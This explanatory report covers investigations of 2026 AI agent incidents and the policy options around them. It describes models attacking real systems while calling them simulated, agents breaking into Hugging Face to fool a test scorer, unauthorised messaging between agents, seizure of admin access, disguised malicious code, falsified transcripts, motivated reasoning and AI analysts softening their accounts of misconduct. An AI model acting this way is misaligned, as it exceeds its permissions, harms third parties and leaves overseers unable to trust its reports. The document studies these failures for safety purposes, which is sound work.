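In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they belonged to a simulation. To test whether the model could recognise a real system, the researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model clearly described the evidence as coming from real systems only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address the question for 27%.

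The model could therefore recognise the signs, but this doesn't show that it recognised them during the incident and wrote the opposite. Unlike the original, the copies were asked directly about each item. The original's instructions also said that there was no internet access, which the copies weren't told. With that kind of context, a pilot in a flight simulator can correctly say that a convincing runway is simulated, even if someone who saw only a photograph of it would say it was real.

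This defence gets weaker as the evidence accumulates. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it carried out the attack, that share had fallen almost to zero, although the model had seen many more signs of the real internet. If it had been weighing the evidence, the share should have risen. The answers also changed abruptly when the software replaced the long transcript with a summary to save space, so the contents of each summary probably mattered too.

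In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the original had judged 31% to be real in its own reasoning. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the mistake was typical of the model in that situation.

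### Answers that depend on who is listening

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people.

That is possible, but asking for a private note may itself prompt a confession. The experiment shows that the supposed audience affects the answer, which is a good reason not to rely on any single answer, but it can't show which answer is sincere. Even in private, Mythos 5 didn't admit possible harm in nearly three-quarters of its answers.

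When the model did concede some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. This assumes the model had a settled belief, but it may have produced a new estimate each time someone asked. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

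Looking inside the model produced results that Anthropic regards as inconclusive on their own. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, but for 44 of them (19%), the tool that describes the model's internal activity produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. In about 4% of the follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the same tool indicated that the model was rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification" may just summarise that text.

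### What changed the model's behaviour

Resampling avoids some of these difficulties because researchers can count what the model does instead of interpreting what it says about itself. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the system it was interacting with was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

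This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely. The belief may still have mattered when it was directly contradicted, though. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued the attack by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

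The researchers then tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were within its limits. They varied how many turns of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the next action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped at once |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The wording was the same each time, so the position of the reminder made the difference. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. The result doesn't show why the position mattered. The model might have been set on finishing the task, or recent text might influence it more than earlier text. Either way, developers shouldn't expect a limit stated once at the start to hold through a run as long as this one, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

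In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model acted against it hardly changed (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator cut the share to zero. Reviewers who blamed both incidents on confusion about what was real would have recommended the wrong fix for Opus 4.7.

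Replays also show whether an event was typical. In July, Anthropic had been reassured that the research model stopped its attack. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further group of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

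Changing the instructions worked much better. Researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every replay at the point where its assigned target had shut down, the model then gave up within four turns. This suggests that the lack of a penalty-free way to stop contributed to the incident, and testers can easily provide one.

### The British institute's replays

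AISI studied its own incident in a similar way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit harmful code to a volunteer's software project. They replaced the transcript up to that point with a summary and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the situation.

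With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

These findings mostly agree with Anthropic's. In both studies, clearer facts changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, while a direct instruction usually stopped it. But a single blunt statement of fact stopped the original attack in Anthropic's replays, while 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's. The position of the text may matter here too, though neither team tested this. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work.

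AISI also examined the quality of the model's reasons, which helps to answer the defence that Mythos 5 was reasonably trusting its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked whether the volunteer was real:

| Argument that the volunteer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it fails |
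|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | It assumes that attacking the volunteer was part of the exercise |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | The model came into use in June 2026 |

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and the one-sidedness is better evidence of that than a wrong conclusion would be. But they knew the volunteer was real when they listed the invalid arguments, and reviewers who know the answer may notice bad arguments for the wrong conclusion more easily than bad arguments for the right one.

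The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They admit their evidence is indirect, because they lack detailed information about the training. Anthropic has that information and found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes at an early stage and 2% at a late one, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded it. Anthropic also points out that many training tasks really are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one when unsure.

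The two studies are only partly independent, because the teams shared and discussed their findings and AISI ran its replays with its own version of an Anthropic testing tool.

AISI and Anthropic also ran wider simulations, and the rates they found depend heavily on the set-up. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver harmful code in 60% of AISI's simulated runs and took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's parallel assessment reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's original tests, which used a real internet connection. The three figures count different things, and Anthropic warns that its own is probably too high because the simulation software actively tries to provoke bad behaviour.

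Newer Claude models did much better in both sets of simulations, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how far the models have improved and how far they have become better at recognising a test. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be more willing to attack, because it expects no harm, but one that thinks somebody is testing its conduct tends to hold back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while newer Claude models raised it much more often.

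### When the analyst is also an AI

Replays help only once investigators know which moments to replay, and finding those moments can take a lot of work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Reading just the messages and files, at half a minute each, would take one person about 15 working weeks.

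The team delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running in the tests. It estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits.

Some of the resulting summaries were too charitable. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR judged the account substantially misleading and had a second AI analyst review it. The second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from other agents. The team saw no outright lying by either analyst and no specific evidence that they had deliberately played down the deception.

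The example doesn't show whether the model was protecting its own kind. A language model may soften its account of anyone's misconduct, or accept the explanation in whatever transcript it reads. The same explanation might also have persuaded a model from another company. Investigators could test these possibilities by giving the same transcripts to models from several developers and to a few human readers, without telling any of them which model had produced the transcripts. They could also include, without saying so, some transcripts whose misconduct they already understand, and count how often each model or reader describes it correctly.

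Both the British and Anthropic studies have the weakness of using language models as graders. AISI used Claude Opus 5 to classify all the models' behaviour, including its own. Anthropic relied heavily on model grading and could not check all the grades by hand. It is most confident in comparisons, because a grader's errors should affect both sides. For instance, if the grader missed a fifth of Mythos 5's admissions of harm, the true rates would be about 34% in private and 16% otherwise, so the private rate would still be about twice as high. But this works only if the grader makes errors equally often in both conditions, and it might recognise an admission more easily in a frank private note than in a hedged public one.

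As a precaution, investigators can require analysts to show their evidence. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Investigators can also have a second analyst see only the model's actions, not its reasoning, because Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's conduct after researchers removed the reasoning.

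Even the record of actions isn't always accurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated because they mistakenly believed an automated scorer would check them. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. Investigators would be much less likely to be misled if they had a second log that the agents could not access.

### Sorting the causes and keeping the records

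What happened inside the model is only part of the explanation of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework, based partly on how aviation classifies human error, that divides causes into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

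The framework also links possible causes to the records needed to test them. Applied to the Mythos 5 incident, it might look like this:

| Kind of cause | Possible cause | Records an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| System | Anthropic left out training tasks that teach restraint | Documentation of the training, and access to the versions of the model |
| Contextual | The instructions said there was no internet, but the connection was open | Logs of what the model was told and did, and information about its tools |
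| Cognitive | The model took signs of the real internet for part of a simulation | Logs that include its written reasoning, and access to the model for replays |

Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as the most immediate causes of an incident, but think they arise from the other two kinds. Investigators who overlook those could stop at "the model reasoned badly", just as other reviews have stopped too early at "pilot error" or "the nurse forgot". Different people can also address different kinds of cause. For example, testers can close an internet connection within a day, but only the developer can change how it trains the next model.

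The framework produces hypotheses but does not rank them. Investigators can use replays to test many contextual causes cheaply, as when the research model gave up once it had permission to. To test a cause in the training, the developer has to train another version of the model, which is far more expensive and usually impossible for outsiders.

Investigators can use only the records that someone has kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the agent's reasoning. Logs can contain users' private information, so keeping them all forever puts privacy at risk, but deleting them too soon can leave incidents undiscovered. Anthropic discovered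 its January 2026 incident in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted its test transcripts after six months.

Investigators need to be able to run the model as well as read its transcripts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to research. METR could read what the model had written and done, but could not question it or replay any of its decisions.

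## Who should investigate serious AI incidents?

METR could not make OpenAI reopen the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because it was there at OpenAI's invitation. An air crash investigator can examine an engine without the manufacturer's consent.

A developer can investigate a serious incident itself or invite outsiders to do it, or a government body can take over. Each arrangement has its own weaknesses:

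| | The developer | Outsiders it invites | A government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Independence | None | Partial, because the developer sets the terms and need not invite them again | High, unless the body also regulates or tests AI |
| Expertise | Knows its own systems best | Strong, but few groups have it | Would have to hire it or borrow it from developers |
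| Speed | Days | Weeks | Probably months |
| Power to publish | Full, including the power to publish nothing | Usually subject to the developer's redactions | Set by law |

The developer has to act first because it can stop the model and may be the only one who knows that there are victims. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and had contacted Hugging Face by the next day. A government body could hardly have done that faster. It is less obvious who should explain the incident afterwards. OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, as Fortune (2026) reported that week. It published the review, but Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI was not required to make so much public.

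The victim of an incident can also investigate it. Hugging Face's own analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had no say over that analysis. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems, so it had little way of knowing why the agents were there.

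### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published a proposal that developers log every case in which an AI agent clearly acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. In a report that May, METR had already counted 44 incidents at several companies.

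According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They should ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They should then look for the origin of the behaviour in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

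Investigators can test how far an AI model would have gone in slightly different circumstances, provided they can run the model. Crash investigators also ask how an accident could have been worse, but they can't run such a test on a pilot. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. All this could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts quickly.

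### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry at OpenAI was narrower. The three investigators spent six days on site in July and August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing.

The agreement limited the three outsiders to seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist and one of the three, explains that they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had got into computer systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work. The period they could examine ended on 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the preceding week. But agents had been exchanging messages without permission during training since May. According to OpenAI's report, the agents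 also gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The outsiders therefore could not examine the days when the agents had the most control over OpenAI's systems.

The model they could not run was responsible for roughly 95% of the activity.

OpenAI agreed beforehand that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Where it did, the two sides worked out wording to tell readers that something was missing. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

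### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics replied that nobody in another industry would call this an independent investigation. Most of them praised the investigators but objected to the terms. OpenAI had chosen the questions and the dates, and could redact the answers. It could also decline to invite METR again, which gives any organisation in METR's position a reason to soften its criticism. OpenAI could still tell the public that outsiders had looked into the matter.

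The strongest evidence for the other side is what the investigators found. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked so that they could fool it. Most people had believed that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. Platformer, whose columnist had repeated the earlier explanation, corrected it after reading the outsiders' 91-page report. The report quotes the agents' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's own account, published the same day (Forlini, 2026), quotes almost none of it. The findings were also unflattering, since only a handful of agents had even briefly considered alerting a human and none had done so.

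The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. It produced a detailed account five weeks after the disclosure, whereas a major air crash investigation normally takes at least a year.

Both sides have a point, because the outsiders could criticise the agents freely but could say very little about the people at OpenAI who had left the agents running, missed the earlier warnings and chosen the fixes. Outside criticism of its model does a company less harm than outside criticism of its management, and only OpenAI reported on its own management. After the crash near Dulles, by contrast, the NTSB could blame the FAA for ignoring a known problem.

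### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms two weeks later:

| | What METR proposed | Inquiry at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Include periods outside the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | Answered questions and collected data | May share confidential information |

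Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, although both sides must agree to any extension. METR will also look at the January 2026 incident, which Anthropic has examined only briefly. The inquiry has already been useful, since Anthropic's staff found that incident while preparing the records for METR.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say whether the better terms led to a better investigation.

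METR's other work shows how much the right to redact can matter. In June 2026, before the attack, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to trust that the possibility of a veto did not affect what they wrote in the first place.

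The redactions were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than redacting silently because readers know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the reasoning.

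An incident investigation may need less secrecy than a study of how a company does its research, since what an agent did to somebody else's servers is seldom a trade secret. But METR also wants to trace bad behaviour back to the details of training, and developers guard those details more closely than almost anything else. Readers are therefore least likely to see the findings about training, which are the ones that could prevent another incident.

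Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes to solve the problem of access by permanently placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the usual check of a finished model before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators would already know the systems when something went wrong. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it is working towards this role itself. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

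### Who may talk to investigators

Access to staff is useful only if the staff are not afraid to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about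 safety.

An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what they shared. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. METR also continued to publish unwelcome findings. On 22 October it reported that, in three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, it and Redwood had found several new weaknesses.

But the dispute can affect other employees regardless of who is right. An OpenAI employee questioned by an investigator next year will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving METR, and may answer briefly. The nurses interviewed after RaDonda Vaught's conviction reacted in much the same way, though they could not all have known the details of her case. Anthropic's agreement addresses this problem by letting staff share confidential information with METR, a term that an employee can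 point to later.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to act on it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

### What the law requires

Developers already have to report some incidents to governments. This is the position in December 2026:

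| | What to report | To whom | How soon | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
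| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If people are in imminent danger, 24 hours, to an authority that can respond | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | No. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. They send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

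These laws cover less than one might expect. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably count only under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls and so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents certainly got round controls, but METR found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either way. The invented murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is almost certainly too minor for any of these laws.

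The reports also stay mostly private. California exempts them from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. This privacy may make developers more candid, but a rival whose tests have the same fault will not hear about it in time, just as TWA's crews never saw United's warning. Neither law requires an independent investigation into why the incident happened, so officials may have only the developer's account of the cause.

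### Databases and the fear of lawsuits

Sean McGregor began planning the public AI Incident Database, which he founded, in 2018 to give developers a shared record of incidents like the one aviation has. Companies and governments were meant to contribute their own records, but they mostly haven't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. Plaintiffs must show harm to sue for damages, so a company that keeps an honest, detailed record of harm is creating evidence they can use against it. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases waiting, and the same reasoning could extend to AI.

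The Hugging Face attack soon led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, which an advocacy group filed on 29 September under California's law on computer access (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

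McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This is realistic, and better than keeping no records. But an engineer who receives only the requirement doesn't learn what went wrong, and people outside the company learn nothing. Congress dealt with the same conflict between learning and liability in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits while leaving the facts available to victims. A similar rule for AI would let investigators publish their reasoning without taking away anyone's right to sue.

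He advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as break-ins, because systems for sharing information about software flaws already exist and few companies object to them. Governments could add other kinds of harm once they have some experience. Such a system would suit the Hugging Face attack but not a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions, which could affect far more people.

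### A public investigation board

Some critics of OpenAI's terms want a law that would require developers to give investigators the kind of access the NTSB has after any incident above a set severity. The investigators could examine the company's decisions as well as the model's behaviour, and the company could not deny them access to the model, which is the main source of evidence.

The United States tried something like this for computer security in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, with members from government and industry. The board had no power to demand evidence, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the email of senior American officials. This suggests that a public body can be blunt even when it relies on cooperation. However, the board was created by executive order rather than by Congress,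 and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation.

An AI board would first need to know what to investigate. Aviation authorities have settled definitions of an accident and an incident. For AI, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many overlapping terms, including failures, hazards, accidents, misuse and adverse events, and create a way to report them to the federal government. McGregor expects a hard political fight over the thresholds. He also warns that security specialists and safety specialists want different things from a report. The lack of settled definitions is a stronger objection to a general reporting law than to a board, which could start with a narrow rule, such as investigating whenever a model breaks into an outsider's systems without permission.

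A confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots could collect the small oddities that never reach a board, such as the unauthorised messages that one OpenAI team noticed in May. But AI employees would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, who number in the thousands, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A report with enough detail to be useful might easily identify the company, and perhaps the employee.

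Developers can also object that every outsider with access to their secrets is another target for thieves. Even careful organisations face this risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government board would need security at least as good as that of the companies it investigates.

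Finding enough investigators may be harder than any of this. The three at OpenAI depended on AI to read most of the evidence for just one week of one incident. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate incidents, but funding doesn't quickly increase the number of people who understand how these models are trained and don't work for the companies that train them.

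The shortage also means that the same few people do several jobs. METR tests models before release, probes companies' monitoring, reviews their risk reports and then investigates their incidents. It published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before that model played a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that METR judged its own earlier work leniently. But Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation so that investigators would not have to judge their own department's decisions. A public board that hired or relied on METR's staff would soon face the same conflict.

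## Which practices carry over to an AI developer?

An AI developer could immediately start holding debriefs like those of surgeons, soldiers and pilots, because a debrief requires no new law or outside investigator. The case for doing so is an argument from analogy with four premises: AI development is hazardous, small failures come before large ones, reviews find the causes of those failures, and developers can act on what they find.

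### Testing the four premises

People who disagree about much else accept that AI development is hazardous. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, says that a well-run refinery accepts roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any one hazard will kill somebody. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. The figures aren't really comparable, since the first covers a single hazard for a year and the second a whole field. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject speculation about future AI and focus on ordinary harm. They describe a program that used the cost of patients' past care to judge how ill they were. Black patients in America spend far less on the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers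 had been worried about bias.

It is less certain that small failures come first. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until he needs it. The essay warns that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. For example, a model trained to pass tests for deception may only become better at deceiving.

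Learning by trial and error is tolerable only while the failures stay small. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October 2026. He said that OpenAI's trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

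Some of this year's incidents support the premise. For example, an OpenAI team saw a warning sign weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewing small failures is worthwhile, but a company that has reviewed them all could still have a large one.

Reviews can find causes, and AI developers can test them with replays, as Anthropic did when it corrected its July explanation.

Developers can make large changes to improve safety. In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. The company says this effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents began. It was willing to put a lot of effort into safety but did not know where the next failure would be. Other companies may be less willing.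 The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's opinion that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care.

### The case against copying

Sceptics on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, expect most practices to transfer badly. Pilots and surgeons work in well-understood fields, so people can write checklists of the right steps in advance. Nobody can do this for most AI research. If a company adopts a burdensome practice that doesn't fit, its staff may follow it only superficially. For example, someone might leave half a form blank because the questions make no sense for a training run. If nothing bad happens, colleagues might start doing the same, and they would then be used to skipping questions by the time an important one came up.

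Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because each uneventful release makes the next one look safe. They concede that the evidence so far would look much the same if the companies were instead learning and adapting.

Even the sceptics would keep honest reporting and a just culture. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a LessWrong post, argues that carriers and hospitals usually see the effects of a mistake soon, while AI researchers may not. It also describes hospitals that adopted high-reliability principles and reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Its author found this hard to believe, with some reason, because the count depended on what the hospitals regarded as a departure from standard care. Even if the figure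 is right, nine years may be too slow for an AI company.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, makes a more technical objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues there built equipment that had to work the first time, such as a sensor for the sun's corona. They knew exactly what it should measure and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its performance. Nobody can say exactly what an AI that founds and runs a company should do on a given day. Byrnes still considers those engineers' practices, which include close analysis of faults and near misses, a bare minimum for AI developers, and he thinks AI companies are nowhere near meeting it. One reader replied that developers needn't specify everything a system should do, only the outcomes it must avoid and the conditions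 that make them possible.

The after-action review avoids part of this problem, because a group can compare its plan with what happened even when no procedure covers the event. But it works best when the result is clear and the group can try again soon, as in a mock battle.

A training run is similar in these respects. Engineers can write down what a new reward should do, the logs record what happened, and the team can restart from a saved version. But no team can run a quick trial to learn whether today's methods will control a far more capable model. Reviews therefore suit the daily work of training, testing and releasing models. They can do much less about the problem that worries Byrnes most, which is a system that has to behave well the first time it can do irreversible harm.

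### Competition, new models and AI agents

Competition is more likely to prevent corrective actions than to prevent the meetings that propose them. A debrief takes half an hour, but discarding three days of model training or delaying a release may put a company behind its rivals. Companies in a hurry are therefore likely to hold reviews but choose weak actions, as many hospitals do. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a release go ahead only if there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people who can stop it not report to those who want to ship it. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but one company can't arrange it alone.

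Models also change much faster than aircraft or operations do. By the time developers finish a long investigation into a model's behavior, customers may be using its successor. Lessons about the software around the model, such as which text the scoring program can read, should stay useful for longer.

When AI agents do the work, there may be nobody who saw what happened, so the debrief has to begin with someone reading the transcript. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies high-reliability principles, including the preoccupation with failure, to groups of agents. Unlike a nurse, who remembers a debrief on her next shift, an agent may start its next task with no memory of the discussion, so someone has to put the lesson into its instructions, tools or training.

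### Would staff speak up?

There is little good research on safety culture in AI companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing company equity. This evidence is weak. A marketing agency ran the survey, and the question put safety and accuracy together, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous fault.

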